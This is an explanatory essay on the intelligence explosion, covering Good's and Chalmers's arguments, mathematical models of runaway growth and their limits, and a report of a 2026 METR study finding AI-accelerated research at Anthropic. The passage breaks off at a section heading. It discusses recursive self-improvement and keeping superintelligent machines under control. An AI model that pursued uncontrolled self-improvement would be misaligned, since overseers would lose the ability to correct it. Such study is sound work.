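# The intelligence explosion and the possibility of a mind that goes beyond space-time

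## What an intelligence explosion is, and three ways a mind might go beyond space-time

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because machines design better machines. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then does the same. The idea has been in print since the 1960s. It raises the question of whether a mind produced this way could escape limits that seem to bind everything physical, such as the speed of light or the inability to reach the past. Proposals that bear on this question come from general relativity, cosmology, the theory of computation and science fiction. No single theory unites them, and most of their inventors were working on other problems.

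### Good's argument and its missing step

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the intelligence explosion argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that an ultraintelligent machine exists.
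2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine surpasses people at designing machines, and can design better ones than people can.
4. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

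Good's argument for an explosion is incomplete, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in part of it in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine can design something better than people can, then it can design something better than itself. This gives one improvement, but an explosion needs a long run of them. The definition of ultraintelligence compares the machine only with people, so it leaves open how each successor compares with the one before.

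The missing assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also shows how it could fail. If a 10 percent gain in one generation makes possible only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on indefinitely, every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 22 percent above the starting point. If each generation instead gains a steady 10 percent, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. Good's premises hold in both cases. The difference between a modest improvement and an explosion depends on whether the gains fade, which is a question of fact about how hard it is to design minds.

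Besides fading returns, the thesis could fail because there might be a ceiling on intelligence, or because more intelligent systems might be no better as designers. Chalmers answers that the thesis needn't hold for all possible systems or all the way up. It is enough that one kind of system can pass on its design skill through, say, a hundred sizable steps. This makes the claim much weaker and easier to believe, though it remains an assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expects an explosion, but his long study of the returns on reinvested intelligence, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, still presents the matter as an open problem.

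Talk of a "10 percent gain in intelligence" also assumes a scale. Chalmers concedes that for almost any scale on which the argument works, one could construct another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it doesn't. He therefore considers particular abilities instead of general intelligence. Programming skill might amplify itself, because good programmers write programs that program well. Other abilities will grow rapidly with it only to the extent that they correlate with it. This matters for questions about space-time, because a machine that was superb at designing chips would also have to be superb at physics. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness, but he thinks it has to be established case by case.

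The comparison with "any man" also has a smaller gap. Thousands of specialists design a modern computer, using the tools and records of a whole industry, so a machine could be better at design than every individual engineer and still be worse than the industry. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a higher standard, describing an explosion as ending in systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". Having many machines helps to get from Good's machine to systems like these.

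### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

A machine could outdo people by thinking faster, by existing in many copies, or by thinking better, and people often switch between these when they argue about superintelligence.

Speed is the easiest to picture. Good guessed that computer pulses would eventually repeat about a million times faster than the brain's, according to extracts from his paper in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. At that ratio, a mind with human abilities would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. Good doubted that pulse speed would be enough, and expected the machine to also need to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once.

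Copies also help, because a human researcher takes decades to raise and train, while a trained program can be duplicated as soon as there is hardware to hold it. Chalmers credits the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff with discussing such a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. A thousand copies can test a thousand designs at once, but they can't do much to shorten a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one.

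Making minds faster or more numerous doesn't guarantee better thinking. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called a human-level mind that is merely sped up "weakly superhuman". He argued that a dog's mind could run fast enough to live through a thousand years and still might never have a single idea that a person would have. He thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind. He found strong superhumanity hard to describe, but expected it to include minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and grow or shrink to fit the problem.

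The three can reinforce one another. Chalmers describes a machine that, within two years of its own subjective time, builds a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If this could go on forever, infinitely many generations would fit into four years of calendar time. He adds that it can't if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or even if energy is finite. He draws the weaker conclusion that speed and intelligence might rise to the limits of what is physically possible, which are probably far beyond the capacities of human brains.

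### What Vinge meant by "singularity"

Many people now take "the singularity" to mean that runaway to infinity, but the word has a different history. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial to his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, and he wrote about technology and ways of life in general, without mentioning intelligent machines. Near an essential singularity in mathematics, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value instead of climbing smoothly to infinity. Ulam didn't indicate whether either man had this technical sense in mind.

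Vinge attached the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the *Omni* piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the passage in which Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As a novelist, he complained that he could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead unless he included a nuclear war to hold progress back.

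The 1993 essay keeps to this sense, defining the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge also mentions an "exponential runaway" there, but an exponential curve is finite at every date. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), a copy of a conversation from the 1990s, Kevin Kelly describes a singularity as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite and asks what that means for culture. Vinge replies that his own claim is very narrow, namely that if people make machines as smart as themselves, smarter ones will soon follow. He says he chose the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) illustrates this unknowability with a flatworm trying to imagine opera.

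Yudkowsky (2007) calls this the "event horizon" school and says it is the original meaning of the term. He distinguishes it from Good's feedback loop and from the belief that technology follows smooth accelerating curves, which lets forecasters put dates on inventions. The strong versions of these views conflict, because nobody can both date the inventions of 2099 from a trend line and hold that the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable.

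The absolute version of Vinge's thesis is too strong. Yudkowsky illustrates the reasoning behind it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did. That is true, but a beginner could still predict that Deep Blue would win and that its bishops would stay on the diagonals. Likewise, a mind whose plans nobody can follow would still be subject to the laws of nature, whatever those turn out to be. Vinge used the black hole as an image of human ignorance, which is a separate matter from what physical black holes do to space-time.

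### Space-time, light and horizons

In physics, an event is something that happens at one place and one moment, like a spark. Three numbers specify where it happens and a fourth specifies when. Space-time is all these places and times taken together, so it has four dimensions. Physicists treat space and time as one thing because, according to Einstein's special theory of relativity, people in relative motion measure different distances and durations between the same two events. But they all measure the same speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers per second.

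No known signal travels faster than light. The limit is tied to cause and effect. If a message could outrun light, some observers would find that it arrived before it was sent, and a suitable relay of such messages could reach the sender's own past. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and some 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. These delays would seem longer to a mind that thinks faster. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, the one-way delay to the Moon would feel like about fifteen days.

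In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter and energy curve space-time, and falling bodies and light follow the curvature. Einstein's equations relate the geometry at each point to the matter and energy there, but they don't determine one overall shape for the universe. Mathematicians have found many solutions, some very odd.

A black hole forms when enough mass is squeezed into a small enough region that the curvature of space-time stops light from getting out. For a black hole that doesn't rotate, the critical radius is 2*GM*/*c*², where *M* is the mass, *G* the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. This is about 3 kilometers for the mass of the Sun and 9 millimeters for that of the Earth. The boundary at that radius is an event horizon, meaning that no signal from behind it can reach a given observer, in this case anyone who stays outside. It has no physical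 surface, so matter and light can fall in freely, but nothing can get back out. The expansion of the universe also produces horizons, since light leaving sufficiently remote galaxies today will never reach us.

Deeper inside the black hole, general relativity predicts that the curvature of space-time grows without limit. Physicists call this a singularity, and most take it as a sign that the theory no longer holds there.

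### Three meanings of going beyond space-time

A mind might use an unusual space-time geometry. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain closed timelike curves, paths that return to their own past without ever exceeding the speed of light. Others are Malament-Hogarth space-times, in which one observer can, in a finite time, receive signals from the whole endless history of another. A mind that used such a geometry would still be entirely inside space-time, but it could reach its own past or get the results of an infinite computation after a finite wait. However, these solutions may not describe any region of the actual universe, or may describe one that falls apart as soon as anything enters it.

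*Making or reshaping space-time.* Any lump of matter bends space-time slightly, so in a trivial sense everyone does this already. In the serious proposals, a mind would make black holes to order or start a new universe that pinches off from this one. These proposals require energy densities far beyond any known technology, and some also require negative energy. Even if a mind made a new universe, it might have no way to enter it or receive signals from it.

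*Running on whatever space-time arises from.* Some approaches to quantum gravity, the search for a theory that covers both gravity and quantum mechanics, treat space-time as a large-scale effect of something more basic, much as temperature is a large-scale effect of moving molecules. If they are right, brains and laptops already run on this deeper level, just as they run on atoms. A mind would go beyond space-time only if it could use the deeper level directly, for computing that ordinary machines can't do. It's unclear what that would involve, because a computation is a series of steps in time, and time may not exist at that level.

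An intelligence explosion doesn't by itself imply any of these. Good's argument is about skill in design, and a designer can only choose among things that physics allows, so no amount of skill will produce a perpetual motion machine. Proponents of the idea accept this. In Yudkowsky's strongest version, machine intelligence surges upward until it "hits physical limits". When Vinge sketched futures without a singularity in 2007, he listed as an additional assumption that nobody ever invents faster-than-light travel.

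If present physics is incomplete, a superintelligence could discover laws that no human has guessed. But discovering them would not change what is possible, and it might just as well find that the loopholes people now hope for are closed.

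## Solomonoff's self-accelerating machine and the mathematics of runaway growth

How close an intelligence explosion could come to the limits of physics depends on how much each advance speeds up the next. In the simplest model, computer designers double the speed of their machines every two years until the designers are themselves programs running on those machines. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed passes every finite value before four years are up.

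Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff. The tidy four-year series comes from later retellings, including one that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a slower doubling time and included money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

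dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The first equation describes spending that buys new researchers at the current price. The second describes how the researchers' work makes computing cheaper. Solomonoff set the constant a at 0.1733 so that a community of fixed size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2. For any positive R, the squared term eventually dominates and c goes to infinity at a finite date.

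If, at starting prices, a year's spending buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, Solomonoff calculates that the infinity comes after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, after 21.51. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

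Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, since it had done so only because new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. "Though infinity is a bit high", he wrote, a hundredfold growth in the research community within 11 years seemed very likely. Even this depends on the model holding until shortly before the infinity, because c in his equation passes 10 about fourteen months before that point and 100 only about six weeks before it.

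*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, presents a model that leaves out money. Each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed V by a fixed factor. If people produce knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the capacity of computer chips. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, the equation becomes dV/dt = V², and V reaches infinity in finite time.

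In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) then varied the exponent. The equation dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1, has the solution x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. This happens at t = 1 when the exponent is 2, and at t = 100 when it is 1.01. Any exponent above 1 makes x infinite in finite time, but it takes longer as the exponent approaches 1.

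### Which kinds of growth reach infinity

Economists write the general version of these models as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the capability of the machines, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which gives the four-year series again. When r is 1.2, each takes about 13 percent less time than the last, and the total time is still finite. When r is exactly 1, all doublings take equally long, and growth is exponential. When r is 0.8, each takes about 15 percent longer than the last, so A still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Within this family, then, any growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning that A would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation continued to hold.

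In 1995, the economist Charles Jones introduced a theory of innovation that includes diminishing returns. In it, dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

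Now suppose the researchers are programs and A measures how efficiently they use computing power. On a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the number of researchers that can run, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this gives the earlier equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular whenever λ is greater than β, even though both effects hold research back. If λ is 0.7, for example, r is 1.2 when β is 0.5, but when β is 0.9, r is 0.8 and there is no explosion.

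The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this model describes an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of artificial labor. The machines become cheaper to run and more numerous, but no single machine gets better at thinking. They could also work on improving their own intelligence, so the model might understate what would happen, but it leaves out Good's actual claim.

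Ord's main concern is that choosing a power of A settles too much in advance. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A). At capability A, a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time to go from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. As long as f(A) stays positive, so that progress never stalls, growth is singular exactly when this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

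Growth at the rate A log A is faster than exponential but still fails the condition, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit. The solution is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. If A starts at about 2.7 and time is in suitable units, A is about 15 after one unit, 1,600 after two and 10^64 after five.

| Rate of growth, dA/dt | How A grows with time t | Infinite at a finite date T? |
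| --- | --- | --- |
| constant | in proportion to t | no |
| √A | like t² | no |
| A | exponentially, like e^t | no |
| A log A | doubly exponentially, like e^(e^t) | no |
| A (log A)² | like e^(1/(T − t)) | yes |
| A² | like 1/(T − t) | yes |

Growth of this intermediate kind could arise if A is the number of artificial researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of the number of its colleagues. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading popularizer of the technological singularity, preferred this equation because it avoids infinity. Ord grants that it occupies a narrow zone, and duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth out of that zone.

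The blow-up condition depends on f(A) for arbitrarily large A, so no finite stretch of data can establish that it holds. Suppose a measure of AI capability, A, grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly like e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though the first few months look like the beginning of a singularity. Growth that looks slow today could also become singular later.

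### Why the length of the loop matters

In all these equations, improvements speed up research instantly. Real machines improve in steps, because somebody has to train a new AI system or build a new chip before it can contribute to the next one. In a stepwise version of growth at the rate A², each step adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. A grows very fast but is still finite after any finite number of steps, because each step adds a finite amount. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity at time 1, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

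To connect steps with dates, Ord introduces the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the self-improvement loop. He then proves that stepwise growth is singular if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into endlessly many stages.
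- The improvements, added together, exceed every finite level.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many steps happen by any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite sum, capability stays bounded however many steps there are. If the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements add up to infinity, infinitely many steps are complete by a finite date, and capability passes every level before then.

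Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. If a loop's generation times are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each trip multiplies capability A by 2^A, then A grows extremely fast, but the times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, the times add up to about 100 units while the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity. When growth happens in steps, a singularity therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the loop shortens.

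Moravec had found the same threshold for computer hardware. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, design times shrink too slowly for a singularity, but they shrink fast enough if it is n² times as fast. The threshold lies near the product n log(n) log(log n) and so on.

People who track AI progress often quote a doubling time instead, which combines how long a loop takes with how much it achieves. This can mislead. If every loop takes a year but the gains grow doubly exponentially, the doubling time approaches zero, yet growth can't become infinite in a finite time because each loop still takes a year.

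The four-year series no longer reaches infinity if the loop has a minimum length. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so after 46.5 months the machine is 32 times as fast as at the start. The next doubling should take about three weeks, but if building and testing a machine always takes at least a month, it finishes at month 47.5. At month 48, when the original series reaches infinity, the machine is 64 times as fast as at the start. It keeps doubling every month, and by month 60 it is about 260,000 times as fast. With a minimum of six months, it would be only 16 times as fast at month 48, and with a minimum of one week, 256 times.

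A floor on generation time turns singular growth into exponential growth, which may still be very rapid. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a fixed AI model can take seconds, but such short loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains should soon run out unless the rest improves too. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades.

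### Measures that reach infinity while machines don't

An infinity on a graph might also be an effect of the measuring scale. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every hundred tasks, then one in every thousand, and then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right only rises from 99 percent to 99.9 percent to 100 percent.

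Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity. When Karl Schwarzschild published his description of a black hole in 1916, the formulas broke down at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a fault of the coordinates, unlike the singularity at the center, which no change of coordinates can remove. A widely used measure of AI capability has a similar weakness. The research organization METR's "time horizon" expresses capability as the length of the tasks a system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, but a system could achieve that and still be worse than people at other things, for example learning from a few examples.

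Switching from A to log A can make an explosion look like steady progress and change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but it doesn't remove a singularity. If A goes to infinity at some date, log A does too, at the same date. The choice of measure matters more when one measure can go to infinity while another stays bounded. For example, unlimited computing power might still not produce good judgment in fields where nobody can reliably score the answers, since much recent training depends on answers that a program can check.

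### Ceilings, and the shape of an explosion with an end

Equations of this kind can be useful even though nobody expects growth to become infinite. Exponential growth describes the start of many processes that later level off, and hyperbolic growth, which dA/dt = kA^r produces when r is above 1, might do the same. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a hyperbolic model, published in 1960, in which world population becomes infinite in 2026. Population grew rapidly for some time, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but United Nations projections from 2019 show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

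Ord lists several places where machine intelligence might level off:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a sufficiently unfair game and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.
- *Resources.* The best possible mind running on one star's energy might be less capable than one with a whole galaxy's. Spreading to other stars is slow, and the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time.
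- *The type of hardware.* An optimal silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program on the same computer.
- *Training data.* A system may lack the information it needs to learn certain skills, especially skills that people don't put into words.
- *The starting point.* The first self-improving system may have flaws that stop the process before any of the other limits matter.

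An explosion could therefore end well below the highest possible intelligence, and two explosions could end at different levels. This matters to the question of a mind beyond space-time because arguments about the far future often assume a mind with every ability physics allows, and a feedback loop could run its full course without producing one.

Combining a ceiling with a minimum generation time gives the path that Ord finds plausible. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As machines take over, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential. Once research is fully automatic, the generation time approaches its minimum and growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, growth slows as capability nears the ceiling. The second phase would look to an observer like the approach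 to a singularity, although none would follow.

### Do the gains keep coming?

None of this undermines Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, because it doesn't need an infinity. His three premises are that there will be human-level AI, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He makes each premise conditional on the absence of "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to prevent it. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

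The last step depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person, suggesting that a relatively small difference in design ability led Turing to design a computer and the average person to design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

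Chalmers answers the charge that he extrapolates without limit by pointing out that a hundred or so steps would be enough. But Turing is still only one data point, which can't show that even ten steps would go well. Thorstad's point about local evidence applies to sceptics too. By Ord's analysis, a few years of weakening returns couldn't rule out an explosion.

Speed complicates the question of what has to grow. Chalmers stipulates that thinking faster, with no other change, doesn't count as being more intelligent. In the four-year series, each doubling takes the artificial researchers two years of subjective time, so only an outside observer would see an explosion. The researchers would experience a steady rate of one doubling every two years, which could continue forever.

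The faster researchers are more intelligent if intelligence means what a mind can achieve before a deadline, but not if it means which problems a mind can solve given unlimited time. By the second definition, Vinge's sped-up dog is no more intelligent than an ordinary dog. Ord's theorem has separate conditions on generation times and gains. Faster thinking can help to satisfy the first, but if A measures the quality of thought, only better designs can satisfy the second.

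Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much intelligence a machine gains by using what it has to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. With the same k among the undelayed neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The multiplication per generation is the same in both cases, so the thousandfold difference in speed comes from the length of a generation.

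Yudkowsky describes three ways machine intelligence could develop, which he calls a "fizzle", a "combustion" and an "explosion". In a fizzle, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. A machine that invests a million units of work gains about 14, and adding those 14 to the original million gains it almost nothing more. In a combustion, AI joins the world economy and gradually raises its growth rate, with no single system contributing much. In an explosion, a system improves itself by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new factories.

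Yudkowsky favors the intelligence explosion hypothesis partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so there is little sign that intelligence becomes exponentially harder to improve. He admits that this comparison is heavily oversimplified. His other reason is that human civilization has never been able to use its discoveries to make brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could, so human economic history may be a poor guide to AI growth.

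The time physical experiments take is a problem for this picture. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who search for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. More intelligent researchers choose better hypotheses, but their tests take just as long. A researcher that picks the best available hypothesis 90 percent of the time, and otherwise guesses, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 percent of the time. When tests took a hundred times longer, even a researcher that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4.

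The result depends on how Luuk set up the simulation. His agents can't invent a quicker test or learn from one experiment what used to take ten, though a better scientist might do both. He also accepts that purely digital work iterates much faster. But he makes a good case that improvements needing new materials or machinery have a minimum generation time that cleverness alone won't remove.

Thorstad argues more broadly that an intelligence explosion needs sustained growth of a kind that usually fades. Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies added more people and money. Thorstad argues that this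 decline comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines won't change it.

The semiconductor figures can be used to argue against him. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies chip capacity by about three million. If the research needed for a doubling rose eighteenfold over that time, it rose about 14 percent with each doubling. In Jones's equation this makes β about a fifth of λ, so r is greater than 1. A doubling of computing efficiency would double the number of machine researchers, while the next doubling would need only about 14 percent more research.

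This calculation assumes that artificial researchers can replace everything that went into better chips, including multibillion-dollar factories, and that ideas won't start running out faster. Economic models have the same weakness on a larger scale. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find hyperbolic growth "hard to avoid" even with declining research productivity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* argues that their result rests on "mammoth assumptions", including that the spread of knowledge can fully offset diminishing returns to other inputs. Diminishing returns don't by themselves rule out an explosion, but nobody has shown that returns will stay high enough to produce one.

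Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

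The rating scale is part of the answer for the games. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. Ord notes that progress that is linear in ratings is therefore exponential in odds. His theorem also shows that equal steps are enough for singular growth if the generation time shrinks quickly. Neither reply helps much when the goal is a practical result such as an accurate forecast, where a thousand times more computing may extend the forecast by a few days.

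Physical limits are the easiest of Thorstad's objections to accept, because Chalmers accepts them too. Growth must end somewhere, and the disagreement is over how far above human ability it ends. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is harder to assess, since it depends on how unlikely an explosion seemed to begin with. The demand is more convincing against an explosion that lasts through many orders of magnitude than against a short burst.

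Bottlenecks limit even a short burst. If machines speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky expects an intelligent system to work around obstacles, but some may be unavoidable, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory. Even so, if AI research ran ten times faster, with no change in the shape of its growth curve, each year would bring the progress that now takes a decade.

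## What METR measured at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, is improving them about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and most of the speedup probably comes from using AI in its own research. METR, the organization behind the time-horizon measure, reached these conclusions after studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks, and published them on 5 November 2026. The findings are evidence of mild recursive self-improvement, with people still directing the work. It is harder to tell whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating.

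### How METR estimated the speed-up

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers had access to test results for unreleased models and to records of computing power, staffing, software output and improvements in training methods. They also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, except especially sensitive ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw and notes that Anthropic held back relevant information in a small number of cases.

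METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number because any single test soon becomes too easy for new models. Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

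METR's estimate depends on models the public can't use. Anthropic's estimates, in the technical documents it publishes with new models, were at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that there was a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. The internal models make that argument hard to defend, but they are few and recent, and outsiders can't test them.

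METR gives reasons why the figure could be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than progress in general. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured one, for example, the speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, so an average since October 2025 could understate the current pace.

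### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic increases its training compute, the computing power it uses to train models, every year, but METR is confident that this growth hasn't accelerated and so doesn't explain Anthropic's speedup. In a text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that it had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to prevent a marked acceleration unless another input grew remarkably fast. AI labor is the obvious candidate.

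Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that these can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI added about 0.7. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. This calculation assumes that the causes add up independently, and there is no comparable company working without AI to check it against. METR is very uncertain about the 80 percent figure.

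Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, double what employees had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for it to run. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in a May review for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing problems that included the sample size and the framing of the questions.

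In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2021–2024. From this increase, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents (programs that write and test software over many steps) have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold increase greatly overstates the growth in output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

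Anthropic also rates how much of its research AI carries out, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, Claude could "lead" 26 percent of the measured work, up from less than 1 percent in February, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person oversees it. Claude did not have full autonomy in any measured area. METR's interviews also indicated that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

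### What Anthropic removed from the report

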